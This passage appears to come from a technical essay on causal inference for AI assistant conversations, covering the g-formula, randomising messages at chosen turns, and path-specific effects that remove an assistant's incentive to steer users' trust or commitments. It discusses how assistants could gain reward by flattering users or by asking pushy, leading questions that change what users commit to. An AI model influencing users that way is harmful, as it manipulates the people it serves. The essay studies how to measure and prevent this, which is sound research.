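The developer wants to know how much more confident tenants would be if the assistant reassured them twice rather than never. The simplest method is to compare tenants who had each experience. The 38 who got two reassuring messages have an average confidence of 51.1 and the 38 who got none average 48.9, a difference of about 2 points.

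This is far too low, because the assistant gives its second reassurance mostly to tenants who doubt. Only 30% of tenants express doubt after a reassuring opening, but 63% of those reassured twice had done so. Doubters are underrepresented among tenants who were never reassured, 37% of whom had expressed doubt, compared with 70% of all tenants given the plain opening.

Researchers usually adjust for a confounder, here by including the reply in a regression. The regression estimates an effect of 0 for the opening and 10 for the second message, and the total of 10 is also too low. The reassuring opening makes doubt less common by 40 percentage points, and doubt lowers confidence by 30 points, so the opening raises confidence by 12 points on average. The regression leaves out those 12 points because it compares tenants who gave the same reply.

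Adjusting for the reply can also introduce collider bias, as *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* points out. Suppose half the tenants are anxious, and anxiety lowers final confidence by 20 points whatever the assistant writes. Anxious tenants express doubt with probability 0.5 after the reassuring opening and 0.9 after the plain one. Calm tenants do so with probability 0.1 and 0.5, so the overall rates are the same as before. Among tenants who express doubt, 83% of those with the reassuring opening are anxious, compared with 64% of those with the plain one, because calm tenants rarely doubt after reassurance. The gap is the same size among tenants who express no doubt. A regression that includes the reply but not anxiety would wrongly attribute 3.8 points of lost confidence to the reassuring opening, and the estimated total effect of that opening would fall from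 10 to 6.2.

### The g-formula

The solution in *Time-varying confounding* is the *g-formula*, which James Robins proposed in 1986. For two messages with one reply between them, it is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y(a_0,a_1)] = \sum_{r} \mathbb{E}[Y \mid A_0=a_0, R_1=r, A_1=a_1]\; P(R_1=r \mid A_0=a_0).$$

The first term is the average confidence of tenants with a given opening, reply and second message. The second term weights those averages by how common each reply is after that opening, regardless of the assistant's second message. If the assistant reassures everyone twice, the expected confidence is $0.3 \times 40 + 0.7 \times 70 = 61$. If it never reassures anyone, the expected confidence is $0.7 \times 30 + 0.3 \times 60 = 39$. The true effect is therefore 22 points, with 12 from the opening and 10 from the second message. It is still 22 if half the tenants are anxious, even if the developer has no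 measure of anxiety.

Reweighting the tenants gives the same answer. Robins, Hernan and Brumback (2000) developed this method in *Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* for treatments like zidovudine. Each tenant's weight is 1 divided by the probability of the second message she got. Of the tenants reassured twice, the 24 who had doubted each count as $1/0.8 = 1.25$ people and the 14 who hadn't each count as $1/0.2 = 5$. This gives 30 doubters and 70 others, the same mix as among all tenants with a reassuring opening, and their weighted average confidence is again 61.

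The simple methods can get even the direction of an effect wrong. *Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures* (Shinozaki and Suzuki, 2020) describes 15,000 imaginary patients for whom two rounds of treatment lower the risk of an outcome from 66% to 48%. In a plain comparison, the risk appears to rise by 12 percentage points. Ordinary adjustment for the variable between the two treatments shows almost no effect. The g-formula recovers the true reduction of 18 points.

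It does so only under three conditions. *Consistency* requires that a tenant who actually got a sequence of messages responded as she would have if the developer had imposed that sequence. *Sequential exchangeability* requires that, among tenants with the same history, those who get one message next don't differ systematically from those who get another. *Positivity* requires that every message in the comparison have some chance of following every relevant history.

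With more turns, the sum has to cover every possible series of replies, which analysts usually can't calculate directly. Instead, as *G-formula with multiple imputation for causal inference with incomplete data* explains, they fit models of the time-varying confounders and the outcome, then simulate what would happen under each treatment plan. In a conversation, the confounders are the user's replies, so this method needs a simulated user, who may respond unrealistically, as can also happen when rerunning a reference policy.

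### Seven effects in one conversation

The 22-point figure applies to only one question about these tenants. If the developer changes the opening and lets the assistant continue as usual, the reassuring opening adds 9.6 points rather than 12. The opening prevents some doubt, so the assistant offers less reassurance later, which reduces the opening's effect by 2.4 points.

Fresh and Shin separate seven such effects, each defined by comparing outcomes after changing a different thing. Researchers often randomise one of these things and then describe their results as if they had randomised another.

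| What changes | Example with the tenants | Does randomising the chatbot identify its effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | Offering one version of the assistant instead of another | Yes |
| Opening message | Reassuring opening or plain opening | Only if the opening itself is random |
| Policy | Always reassuring or never reassuring | Yes, if the policy is random and stays the same for every user |
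| A message, given the history | A second reassurance after a doubtful reply | No |
| Whole conversation | One complete transcript or another | No |
| Feature | A more reassuring conversation or a less reassuring one | No |
| Dosage | Five reassuring messages or one | No |

An effect is identified if enough data from the experiment would reveal it without further assumptions about who received which treatment. A developer who randomly assigned tenants to an always-reassuring or never-reassuring assistant could find the 22-point difference by subtracting one group's average from the other's. The g-formula is useful because it can recover the same number from logs of an assistant that followed neither rule.

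*Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025) gives an example of an assignment effect. The trial randomly assigned 915 American adults to no message, expert-written materials, a single AI-generated message or a chatbot. The single message and the chatbot each raised intentions to take a stool test by about 13 points out of 100, with no significant difference between them, though people spent three minutes longer with the chatbot. This is good evidence about which of the two to offer, but it doesn't establish that the chatbot's later messages had no effect, because its conversations may have started less persuasively than the single message and then caught up.

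*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) is more relevant to a designer worried about flattery. Participants discussed tasks with a chatbot before making decisions. The chatbot's two versions differed only in their system prompts, one of which made it more sycophantic. Comparing them identifies the prompt's effect over the whole conversation, but not the effect of any particular flattering message. Fresh and Shin add that a policy effect is well defined only if the chatbot doesn't adapt to what it learns from other participants.

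A developer who only randomises the start of a conversation can isolate only the opening message's effect, and only when the assistant writes first. With most assistants the user writes first, so the assistant's first answer is already a response to her message, and Fresh and Shin treat it like any other message in the conversation.

### Four sources of bias

Fresh and Shin set out four biases that arise when researchers compare messages, features or conversations that they didn't randomise.

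One problem is selection through the conversation history. Users help write the history that determines the next message, so users who get different messages also tend to differ in other ways. This is why the tenants who were reassured twice seemed hardly more confident than those who were never reassured.

Holding the history fixed should remove this bias. Fresh and Shin doubt that it does, because a transcript may not capture a user's changing beliefs or engagement. Their objection seems weaker for a chatbot than for a human adviser, because they define a chatbot's policy as choosing each message from the history alone. If the log contains everything the model received, two users with identical logs had the same chance of getting each next message, even if their private thoughts differed. The bias remains if the model also used something missing from the log, such as its memory of earlier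 sessions, or if the analyst keeps only part of the history.

A second bias comes from bundling, where messages differ in several ways at once. A more reassuring message may also be longer, more specific or more expert in tone, so a difference in outcomes may have little to do with reassurance. Randomising complete messages doesn't solve this, because those other differences remain. *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials* (2025) illustrates both problems. The trial randomly assigned parents to a chatbot or to other materials about HPV vaccination. The researchers then used regression to relate vaccination intentions to how often the chatbot used techniques such as affirmation and reflective listening. The trial had not randomised those techniques, so a parent who was already open to vaccination may have given the chatbot more to affirm.

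Better experimental materials can reduce bundling. *AI-assisted design and analysis of experiments with unstructured treatments* (2026) describes a method for choosing how often to show each text. The method balances the texts' other measured features between groups while staying as close as possible to how often such texts naturally occur. In one illustration, which compares comments with and without profanity, an AI system can help by writing a clean version of each comment. To study flattery, a developer could write pairs of messages that give the same advice, one flattering and one not, and balance their length and confidence, though unmeasured features could still differ.

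The third bias affects comparisons of whole conversations, because these also reflect differences between the users, as with the therapist and the troll. Dosage, the fourth case, has the same problems as the features it adds up. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), conversations lasted between 2 and 10 turns, and the person being persuaded could stop after the second. Comparing long conversations with short ones in such data would mean comparing people who wanted to continue with people who didn't.

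Fresh and Shin suggest a partial solution for features that can't be randomised, using the random assignment as an *instrument*. The analyst divides the effect of assignment on the outcome by its effect on the feature. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) explains that the result applies only to "compliers", the people whose exposure changes with their assignment. In an experiment with an uncivil chatbot, the troll would be a complier. The therapist would not, because the therapist's conversation stays civil either way.

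The method also assumes that no one responds in the opposite direction, by becoming more civil when the chatbot is rude. It further assumes that assignment affects the outcome only through the feature, which seems especially doubtful for flattery, because a prompt that makes an assistant more flattering probably also changes its advice. If the assignment barely changes the feature, the estimate is useless. In the textbook's example, which uses cigarette prices as an instrument for quitting smoking, the estimated weight gain is 2.4 kg, with a 95% confidence interval from −36.5 to 41.3 kg.

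### Why almost every history is unique

The analyst can fill in every row of the tenants' table because there are only two kinds of reply and two kinds of message, but this is impossible with real text. Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, consider a lecturer who wants to know which course description attracts the most students. Almost no description appears twice in the university's records, so she has no group of similar courses to measure its effect against. Even if she had such a group, she couldn't use the best description for every course.

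Estimation is harder in conversations because the text accumulates. Yu, Koukorinis and colleagues (2024) note in *Structured Learning of Compositional Sequential Interventions* that when there are many possible actions at each step, a large dataset may contain no two people who received the same set of actions, even ignoring the order. Randomisation can't reveal the effect of a combination that nobody received. Yu and colleagues therefore assume that each action rescales a person's hidden characteristics and that the rescalings multiply. They treat a repeated action as a new one, so a second compliment would need its own estimate.

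Positivity fails even with simple labels if the conversation is long enough. Suppose the assistant reassures tenants with probability 0.2 whenever they express no doubt. A tenant who never expresses doubt would get ten reassuring messages in a row about once in 9.8 million conversations. If such a run appeared in the data, the weighting method would count that tenant as 9.8 million people. *Bayesian Causal Inference* (2022) warns of this sensitivity to extreme weights as the number of time periods grows.

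*GenAI Powered Dynamic Causal Inference with Unstructured Data* (Nakamura and Imai, 2026) avoids the need for such sequences by using *stochastic interventions*, which change how likely a feature is at each point instead of requiring it every time. The paper applies this method to an experiment on American support for protesters in Hong Kong, in which researchers had randomly combined arguments into more than 500,000 possible texts and about 4,000 people each read one. The effect of mentioning an earlier American commitment to Hong Kong depended on where in the text it appeared.

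The method requires a feature that can be added or removed without changing the rest of the passage. A specific argument may meet this condition, but Nakamura and Imai point out that a passage's ideological orientation does not, because changing it also changes the content and rhetoric. Warmth in an assistant's answer is probably harder to isolate than an argument but easier than ideological orientation. The Hong Kong texts were also fixed in advance, so no reply could affect the next sentence.

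### Replacing the history with a summary

The analyst can also compare users whose histories are similar in some chosen respect. Fresh and Shin write this as a summary of the history, $S_t = \phi(H_t)$, which might record the topic, the emotional tone or whether the conversation has been civil so far. The analyst then estimates the message's effect within each type of history and can average across types. The average depends on how common each type is, so the same message could have different average effects on two groups of users even if its effect within each type were the same in both groups.

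The summary has to include everything in the history that affects both the next message and the outcome. In the tenant example, suppose the summary records the opening but not whether the tenant expressed doubt. Among tenants with a reassuring opening, average confidence is 51.1 for those who got a second reassurance and 57.1 for those who got a plain second message. The second reassurance therefore appears to lower confidence by 6 points, but it actually raises confidence by 10.

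Analysts could remove the selection bias by comparing users with the same full conversation history, but no two users share one. Matching on a short summary of the history leaves many users to compare, but the summary may omit the detail the assistant was responding to. Unlike an outside researcher, a developer can rerun the model on a recorded history to estimate how likely each kind of next message was.

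### The incremental stylistic effect

Zhang and colleagues simplify the treatment instead. It makes little sense to ask what would happen if everyone wrote "the prince proposed to the princess", since that sentence would be useless in an essay about animals. But a writer can make almost any text slightly more formal. Their *incremental stylistic effect* (ISE) measures how much the outcome changes when the style of every edit shifts by a very small amount $\delta$:

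$$\text{ISE} = \lim_{\delta \to 0} \frac{\mathbb{E}[Y(\{f_t + \delta\})] - \mathbb{E}[Y(\{f_t\})]}{\delta}.$$

Here the function $f_t$ reduces the text at step $t$ to a few numbers describing its style, given what came before. Zhang and colleagues prove that a version of the g-formula identifies this effect under sequential exchangeability and positivity for the style. Positivity for the style is a much weaker requirement than positivity for exact words.

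Their algorithm, CausalCollab, first uses a neural network to find common style changes in past collaborations between people and language models. It then fits a model of the outcome and applies the g-formula by simulation. They tested it on three datasets: essays and stories written with GPT-3 (CoAuthor), dialogues that ChatGPT generated by talking to itself (Baize), and replies to hate speech (DIALOCONAN).

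The tests check whether a method has learned the effect of the editing or just a correlation. For example, 80% of argumentative articles were formal in the CoAuthor data used for training, but only 20% were in the counterfactual test data. The table gives the average squared error on the counterfactual data, where lower is better.

| Method | CoAuthor | Baize | DIALOCONAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.353 | 0.351 | 0.489 |
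| Style summary only | 0.407 | 0.276 | 0.357 |
| Adjustment for the history only | 0.252 | 0.346 | 0.488 |
| Both (CausalCollab) | 0.219 | 0.232 | 0.272 |

Neither part worked well alone on all three collections, but together they gave the lowest error on each. Principal component analysis, a much simpler way of summarising style, did as well as the neural network when combined with the adjustment. ChatGPT wrote the counterfactual texts and judged the outcomes, such as formality and helpfulness, so the results show that the method can undo a known correlation, but not that it predicts how people would respond.

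The method uses the user's edits as the treatment, so a researcher studying an assistant's influence would have to use the assistant's messages instead and ask what happens if every message becomes slightly more flattering. This change might make one assumption easier to defend. Zhang and colleagues assume that the visible text captures everything that affects both an edit and the outcome. A skilled writer may edit differently and also produce better work for reasons that never appear in the text, whereas an assistant's messages depend only on its input. But the assistant's most common changes of style may not include flattery, and a style that the algorithm finds may mix flattery with legitimate kindness.

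### Randomising messages at chosen turns

Developers can avoid much of this difficulty by randomising messages during the conversation. Suppose a fair coin, rather than the tenant's doubt, determines whether the assistant reassures her in its second message. Tenants reassured twice then express doubt at the usual rate of 30%, and those never reassured at the usual rate of 70%. The simple comparison that gave 2 points now gives 22.

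Fresh and Shin propose such a design for conversations. At a chosen turn, the researcher looks at the history, decides whether the conversation is eligible and, if so, randomly selects the next message from a set of acceptable ones. With $Q_t = 1$ for an eligible conversation, the design identifies

$$\mathbb{E}[\,Y(H_t, a_t) - Y(H_t, a_t') \mid Q_t = 1\,].$$

The average covers only the histories at which the researcher intervened. A developer who randomised reassurance only after doubtful replies would learn nothing about its effect on confident tenants. But the developer can estimate this average without finding two tenants with the same history, because randomisation balances the histories between the groups. The developer needs to match histories only to learn how the effect varies between kinds of history.

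The design resembles a *sequential multiple assignment randomised trial* (SMART), in which researchers randomise each participant at several decision points, and the later options may depend on how the participant responded to earlier treatment. A SMART typically aims to find the best plan for adapting treatment, such as what to try next when a first therapy fails. Fresh and Shin use the same structure to learn what a particular message does.

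Randomising messages inside a live chatbot conversation still seems rare. Large persuasion experiments usually randomise once per conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), for instance, varied the model, whether it used personal data, which of eight rhetorical strategies it followed, and whether participants had a dialogue or read a single message. Each participant kept the same combination throughout.

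Two other studies come closer. In *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025), participants received one motivational message a day for about a month, and each day the researchers randomly chose which of five systems would select or write it. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) randomised students in a psychotherapy class after every practice session. They got AI feedback or none, and reflected on either the whole session or individual utterances, with all four combinations equally likely regardless of what had happened before. The trial measured the immediate effect of each combination, averaged over the students' histories. Students chose when to practise, so some were randomised many more times than others.

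Both studies randomised between interactions, after a day or a session had ended. Within a conversation, the next message has to make sense as a reply to what the user just wrote, so the developer could have the assistant write two suitable replies, one reassuring and one plain, and pick one at random. Fresh and Shin also suggest restricting the assistant to a fixed set of messages at each turn, which makes the same histories recur more often but the conversation less natural. With either method, the same words can mean different things after different histories. Their example is "I understand your concern about democratic institutions", which may seem sincere after a respectful exchange and patronising after a dismissive one.

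If a fair coin decided whether the assistant gave reassurance at each of ten turns, only about one conversation in a thousand would contain reassurance every time, so a developer would need a huge experiment to measure the effect of that exact sequence. Randomising only one or two turns per conversation is far more practical for estimating the effect of a single message, including everything it leads the user and the assistant to write afterwards.

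## Why the user's reply makes path effects hard to identify

Developers can measure a message's total effect on the score by randomising messages. A path-specific objective includes only the part of that effect that passes through approved paths, and even unlimited experiments may not isolate that part. The main obstacle is that the user's reply can lie on both an approved path and a delicate path.

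Suppose an assistant asks a tenant whether she wants to take her landlord to court. Her answer tells the assistant whether to write a formal claim or an offer to settle, and designers would approve of the question affecting the letter through this path. But giving the answer also commits her to that choice. If designers treat her commitment as delicate, they have to combine two replies when they score the question. They should work out the letter from her reply to the question the assistant asked, and her commitment from the reply she would have given to a default question.

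### The recanting witness

Avin, Shpitser and Pearl analysed this structure in 2005. Their central concept, which Steen and Vansteelandt explain in *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018), is the *recanting witness*, a variable that the action affects directly and that lies both on a path whose effect the analyst wants to count and on one whose effect they want to leave out. The name refers to a witness who changes their story. In the tenant's case, the calculation treats her reply as an answer to the real question when it works out the letter, but as an answer to the default question when it works out her commitment.

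Avin, Shpitser and Pearl proved that data can identify a path-specific effect if and only if there is no recanting witness. Their theorem applies to graphs with no hidden variables, where each variable has its own independent source of randomness. Farquhar and colleagues state the condition backwards, but their conclusion that experiments cannot identify their objective over more than one time step still follows from the correct version. The witness in their graph is the robust state just after the first action, which in a conversation includes the user's reply.

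Adjusting for the reply doesn't help here either, because it removes everything the question achieves through the reply, including the better choice of letter.

Miles, Shpitser and colleagues (2014) faced the same difficulty in *Quantifying an Adherence Path-Specific Effect of Antiretroviral Therapy*, which compared HIV drugs in Nigeria. They wanted to know how much of the difference in the drugs' effectiveness arose because patients took some more reliably than others. Toxicity in the first six months was a recanting witness because it could make patients skip later doses and could also make treatment fail directly, for instance by preventing the body from processing the drug properly. They therefore settled for a narrower effect, the one that reaches later pill-taking without passing through toxicity or earlier pill-taking. A requirement to take pills with meals could have such an effect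 on patients who are short of food.

They add that researchers who recorded toxicity and pill-taking at more points in time could identify only the paths that run straight from the drug to pill-taking at one of those points. In a conversation, the equivalent would be the effects of a message that don't pass through any earlier reply. A message can have such effects because it stays in the history and in the user's memory. But a clarifying question is useful because of the answer, so an objective limited to these paths would give the assistant no credit for asking one.

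### Two populations that no experiment can distinguish

A small example shows why more data doesn't help. Suppose the assistant can ask a tenant about court plainly, which is the default, or pushily. Half of tenants say yes in either case. The assistant writes a claim after a yes and an offer to settle after a no. The tenant then scores the letter 1 if it matches her commitment and 0 if it doesn't.

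Two very different populations fit this description:

| Population | Tenants who would say yes to the plain question | Tenants who would say no to the plain question |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Say yes to the pushy question | Say no to the pushy question |
| Contrary | Say no to the pushy question | Say yes to the pushy question |

The contrary tenants are an extreme case, but being pushy can persuade a hesitant person and put off someone who was already willing.

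A developer who randomises the wording gets the same results from both populations. Half the tenants say yes to each question, and all of them give a score of 1, because the letter and the commitment come from the same reply. If the developer overrode the assistant and sent tenants who said yes an offer to settle, those tenants would give a score of 0 in both populations. Even if the developer could set the letter and the commitment separately, the results would be the same in both populations, because the score depends only on whether the two match.

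The path-specific score of the pushy question does differ between the two populations. It combines the letter that follows from the tenant's reply to the pushy question with the commitment that follows from her reply to the plain one. Steady tenants give the same reply to both questions, so the letter always matches the commitment and the score is 1. Contrary tenants give opposite replies, so the letter never matches and the score is 0. The plain question scores 1 in both populations. Training on this objective would therefore favor neither wording if the assistant's users were steady and would teach it to avoid the pushy one if they were contrary, and no data could settle which training signal was right.

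In general, if $R(a)$ is the reply to the real message and $R(\bar{a})$ the reply to the default, the path-specific score is

$$\sum_{r,\,r'} s(r, r')\; P\big(R(a) = r,\; R(\bar{a}) = r'\big),$$

where $s(r, r')$ is the average score when the letter answers reply $r$ and the commitment comes from reply $r'$. A developer can estimate $s$ by deliberately sending some tenants the wrong letter. The second term is the probability that the same tenant would give reply $r$ to one question and $r'$ to the other. Experiments cannot reveal it, because each tenant can hear only one of the questions first. If she then hears the other, she already has an earlier answer to live up to. As Shpitser (2012), in *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding*, points out, an experiment would need some way to return people to the state they were in before the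 first treatment.

This missing probability matters only if the two paths interact. Suppose the right letter added 3 points to the score and the tenant's commitment added 4, each regardless of the other. The average score would then depend only on how common each reply is after each question, which an experiment can measure. Under the matching rule, by contrast, a letter's value depends entirely on what the tenant has committed to. Real ratings probably fall between these extremes, since people judge help partly by whether it suits what they now want.

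An assumption about how people respond can also supply the missing probability. Suppose 90% of tenants say yes to the pushy question. If pushiness never turns a yes into a no, an assumption called *monotonicity*, then 50% of tenants say yes to both questions, 10% say no to both, and 40% switch from no to yes. The letter matches the commitment for 60% of tenants, so the score is exactly 0.6. Without monotonicity, the data are consistent with any score from 0.4 to 0.6.

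### Hidden traits and longer conversations

The theorem about witnesses assumes there are no hidden variables, but conversations have many. A user's temperament, for example, may affect every reply. Shpitser extended the theorem to graphs with treatments at several points in time and hidden common causes.

His version replaces the single witness with a *district*, a group of variables connected by hidden common causes, directly or in a chain. A district is *recanting* if an approved path and a delicate path from the same action both enter it, even at different variables. Experiments can identify the path-specific effect if and only if no district is recanting.

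Shpitser's main example is a simplified HIV treatment with two rounds of medication. A patient's unmeasured general health affects toxicity in the first round, toxicity in the second round, and survival, so these three variables form one district. Pill-taking in each round forms its own district. Experiments can then identify the effect that the drugs have only through pill-taking. They cannot do so if a hidden factor also links pill-taking in the second round to toxicity, or if pill-taking in the first round affects toxicity in the second.

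This result weakens an otherwise promising way to divide the user state, which is to put the evidence a tenant has weighed on the approved path and her uncritical trust on the delicate one. Her education, for example, may affect both how well she understands a clause in her lease and how readily she trusts an assistant. If designers haven't measured education, evidence and trust belong to the same district, and that district is recanting even if no reply lies on both paths.

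In a longer conversation, the same hidden traits affect every reply and the final score, so the replies and the score all belong to one district. If even one message has both an approved path and a delicate path into that district, experiments can't identify the path-specific effect of the whole series of messages. The number of missing probabilities also grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no replies can form 1,024 series with the real assistant and 1,024 with the default one, which makes more than a million possible pairs.

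### Methods that change the question

Statisticians have mostly responded by estimating something slightly different. For training, a substitute also has to remove the control incentive on the delicate state.

| Method | What it requires | Question it answers | Is the control incentive on the delicate state removed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged paths | No hidden common causes | How much of the effect passes through the reply? | Only if designers block all of it |
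| Random draws | Data on all common causes | How would the message score with the delicate state of a random user who got the default? | Yes |
| Recanting twins | Data on all common causes | How much does a path matter if two different users supply the reply's two roles? | Only if the delicate state comes from the default |
| Separable effects | Content and framing that developers can vary separately | What would this content earn in a plain framing? | For framing, but not for content |
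| Proximal methods | Two suitable proxies for a hidden state | Either a path that bypasses the hidden state or a random-draw effect | As for the chosen effect |
| Bounds | Few extra assumptions | Which scores are compatible with the data? | Yes, but a new incentive can appear |

The least ambitious method is to stop separating paths that share a reply. Zhou and Wodtke (2025), in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, consider a treatment that affects an outcome directly and through two variables, the first of which also affects the second. This creates four paths, but they estimate only three effects because they combine the two paths that pass through the first variable. Designers who combined the paths through a reply would have to approve or block all of them. Approving them would let the assistant earn credit by getting the user to commit herself, while blocking them would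 give it no credit for asking what she needs.

### Drawing the delicate state at random

Díaz, Williams and Rudolph (2022) estimate *interventional effects* in *Efficient and flexible causal mediation with time-varying mediators, treatments, and confounders*. To score a message this way, designers would use the delicate state of a randomly chosen user who got the default message, instead of the state this particular user would have had after that message, so they would not need to know how the same person would respond to two different messages.

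Díaz and colleagues applied the method to a trial of two medications for opioid addiction to estimate how far differences in craving explained differences in drug use in the fourth week. They measured craving every week and allowed for changes in depression and withdrawal symptoms. The method needs data on everything that affects both the delicate state and the score, so unmeasured traits can still bias its estimates. It also works only for states with a limited number of categories, because it sums over every possible series of values. With five levels of trust and ten turns, there are about 9.8 million series.

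In the tenant example, the pushy question scores 0.5 in both populations, because a random commitment matches the letter half the time. The plain question also scores 0.5. The method gives a definite answer by ignoring the difference between steady and contrary tenants.

Training on that answer would remove the control incentive, because the assistant's message cannot affect a draw from users who got the default. But it would also remove much of the assistant's reason to use the reply. An assistant that sent every tenant a formal claim would score 0.5 too. Designers could reduce this problem by drawing from users with similar earlier messages. If those messages made both the reply and the commitment 90% predictable, a letter based on the reply would match the drawn commitment 82% of the time.

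The draw must not depend on anything that happens after the message being scored. Díaz and colleagues mention an earlier version of interventional effects that draws the mediator based on everything that has happened so far. In a conversation, that would include the user's reply to the scored message. The message could then influence the filled-in state, and the control incentive would return.

### Recanting twins

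Díaz proposed another method in 2023, and *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (Le, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compares it with exact path-specific effects. The method keeps the user's own reply for one of the two roles and uses a *recanting twin* for the other, which is a reply drawn at random from those that similar users would give. The resulting effect is always zero if the path affects no user.

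Le and colleagues show that twin effects equal the exact effects if the outcome follows a linear model in which the two paths don't interact. If the paths interact, twin and exact effects still have the same sign as long as each path moves the outcome in the same direction for everyone. Flattery might not meet this condition, since it wins over some people and irritates others.

Le and colleagues simulated 320 combinations of settings for different types of variable to see how often the two kinds of effect disagree without this condition. The two scenarios closest to a yes-or-no reply have a binary witness and a continuous later mediator. In these scenarios, the two kinds of effect gave different rankings of the four paths in 56% and 60% of settings. They gave opposite signs for the path through the witness alone in 13% and 24% of settings, and for the path through both variables in 23% and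 37%. When the outcome was also binary, effects with opposite signs usually differed by less than 0.05, so many of these disagreements were small.

Ranking disagreements became more common as the correlation between each person's two possible witness values became more negative. This correlation is 1 for the steady tenants and −1 for the contrary ones, and no experiment can measure it. The twin method gives the path through the letter an effect of zero in both populations, which is correct only for the steady tenants. Le and colleagues also derive a limit on the difference between twin and exact effects when the outcome has two values. For these tenants, the limit is 1, the largest possible error.

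Twin effects don't always remove the control incentive. To measure the path through the letter, the method changes the reply that determines the letter and holds the commitment at the value that a twin's reply would produce. If designers take the twin from users who got the default message, the assistant gains nothing by changing the commitment. But the method also lets them take the twin from users who got the real message. The assistant could then gain by making users more committed if this increased the letter's effect.

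The method also produces a fifth component, which belongs to neither path alone, so designers would have to decide whether to reward it. A nonzero value indicates that the witness plays both roles. But its size did not predict disagreements in the simulations, and it is zero for the tenants even though their replies play both roles.

### Separable effects

The earlier method of scoring a message's content in a plain framing estimates what statisticians call *separable effects*. Steen and Vansteelandt illustrate these with placebo-controlled trials. Taking a drug has a chemical effect and also leads the patient to expect an improvement. A placebo removes the chemical effect but keeps the expectation. The separation fails if side effects reveal who got the real drug, so researchers have developed active placebos that imitate the side effects.

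The effects of content and framing can rarely be separated cleanly in a conversation, because the user's reply usually responds to both. When it does, the score in a plain framing is not a path-specific effect, but developers can still train on it.

The pushy and plain questions about court have the same content, so both score 1 whether tenants are steady or contrary. An assistant trained this way has no incentive to be pushy.

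The assistant may still have an incentive to influence the user through the content of its messages, even if it words them plainly. For example, asking a tenant whether she wants to go to court may commit her to a lawsuit in a way that asking what outcome she wants would not. Designers would need to restrict the assistant's choice of content separately from its wording.

### Hidden states and proximal methods

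The reply is visible in the transcript, but a recanting witness can also be a hidden feeling, such as the tenant's resentment towards her landlord. *Proximal* methods use two measured variables, called proxies, that carry information about the hidden one.

*Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (Wu, Bai and Cui, 2026) uses proxies to estimate the effect along a path that bypasses the hidden witness. Training on this effect would remove the incentive to influence the witness but also give no credit for approved effects that pass through it. The method still relies on untestable assumptions about how the same person would respond under different treatments. If the hidden witness is categorical, each proxy needs at least as many categories.

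The proxies also have to satisfy strict conditions. One is that neither proxy can have any remaining connection with the later mediator once the analyst has accounted for the hidden state. Suppose a developer wants to know how the assistant's first message affects the score through its second message (the later mediator), apart from the user's resentment (the hidden state). An angry reply fails this condition as a proxy for resentment because the assistant reads it before writing the second message. The developer would need a proxy the assistant cannot see, such as a private questionnaire, which might itself affect how the user feels.

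Zhang, Shan and Li (2026), in *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Unmeasured Treatment-Induced Confounding*, use proxies to estimate interventional effects instead. They study how far discrimination explains racial differences in life satisfaction, where socioeconomic status is a confounder that race may affect. Their method allows one of the proxies to directly influence the mediator, so an angry reply could serve as that proxy even if it influences the assistant's next message. But the proxy must not affect the outcome except through the mediator. If writing the angry reply makes the user angrier, as self-signalling would predict, the reply is unsuitable here too.

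The effect that Zhang, Shan and Li estimate uses a random draw, so the earlier conclusion about control incentives applies. A developer should estimate it from a fixed set of conversations, because if the proxies from each new conversation went into the reward, the assistant could gain by influencing them.

### Training on bounds

Designers could also accept that the data allow a range of scores and train the assistant on the lowest one. This seems cautious. Every score in the range uses the user's commitment under the default question, so the assistant gains nothing by changing the user's commitment.

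However, the width of the range depends on the message. In the tenant example, if half of tenants say yes to a pushy question, its score could be anywhere from 0 to 1. If 90% say yes, the range is 0.4 to 0.6, and if everyone does, the score is exactly 0.5. The lower bound therefore rises from 0 to 0.5 as the question becomes more leading. The plain question still scores best, at 1, because it is the default. But among the alternatives, training on the lower bound would favour questions that push all users towards the same answer, which would change users' commitments as a side effect.

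Separable effects look the most practical of these methods for conversations with real users, because a developer can test them directly without measuring anyone's state of mind. Random draws also protect against influence through content, but only if designers can measure the delicate state. Using random draws also makes help that fits a particular user look less valuable than it is.

### Replaying simulated replies

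With a simulated user, a developer can record the reply to the pushy question, return the user to her earlier state, and ask the plain question with all the random draws unchanged. No experiment on people can do this. Because both replies are available, the path-specific score has a definite value. Farquhar and colleagues rely on this when they compute their objective in simulation.

The value depends on how the program turns random draws into replies. Suppose a simulator picks a random number between 0 and 1, and the tenant says yes to the plain question if the number is below 0.5. A steady tenant follows the same rule for the pushy question, while a contrary one says yes to it only if the number is 0.5 or higher. Both programs produce yes and no equally often after either question, so a developer could not choose between them by comparing their transcripts with real ones.

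With a language model as the simulated user, this choice can be hard to notice. Suppose tenants can also answer "unsure", which leads to a third kind of letter. The model gives yes, no and unsure probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% after the plain question, and 60%, 30% and 10% after the pushy one. One way to sample an answer is to lay the three probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and see where a random number falls. Another is to add a particular kind of random noise, called Gumbel noise, to the logarithm of each probability and choose the answer with the highest total. Both methods produce the right proportion of answers to each question, but they pair the answers differently:

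| How the simulator links the two replies | Path-specific score of the pushy question |
|---|---|
| Same random number, answers in the order yes, no, unsure | 0.80 |
| Same random number, answers in the order no, yes, unsure | 0.90 |
| Same Gumbel noise for each answer | 0.87 |
| New random numbers for each reply | 0.41 |

The order matters because a longer "yes" section pushes the sections after it along the line, so some numbers that meant "unsure" after the plain question mean "no" after the pushy one. Nothing about the tenant determines this order, but the order can change which message the assistant learns to send. For example, a third question with a score of 0.85 under every method would rank above the pushy question in the first row and below it in the second.

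A language model writes a reply piece by piece, and each piece affects the ones that follow, so reusing the random numbers in order may not keep longer replies similar. Once two replies differ by a word, a number used to pick a verb in one may be used to pick a noun in the other. The later parts may then have little more in common than if the simulator had used new numbers.

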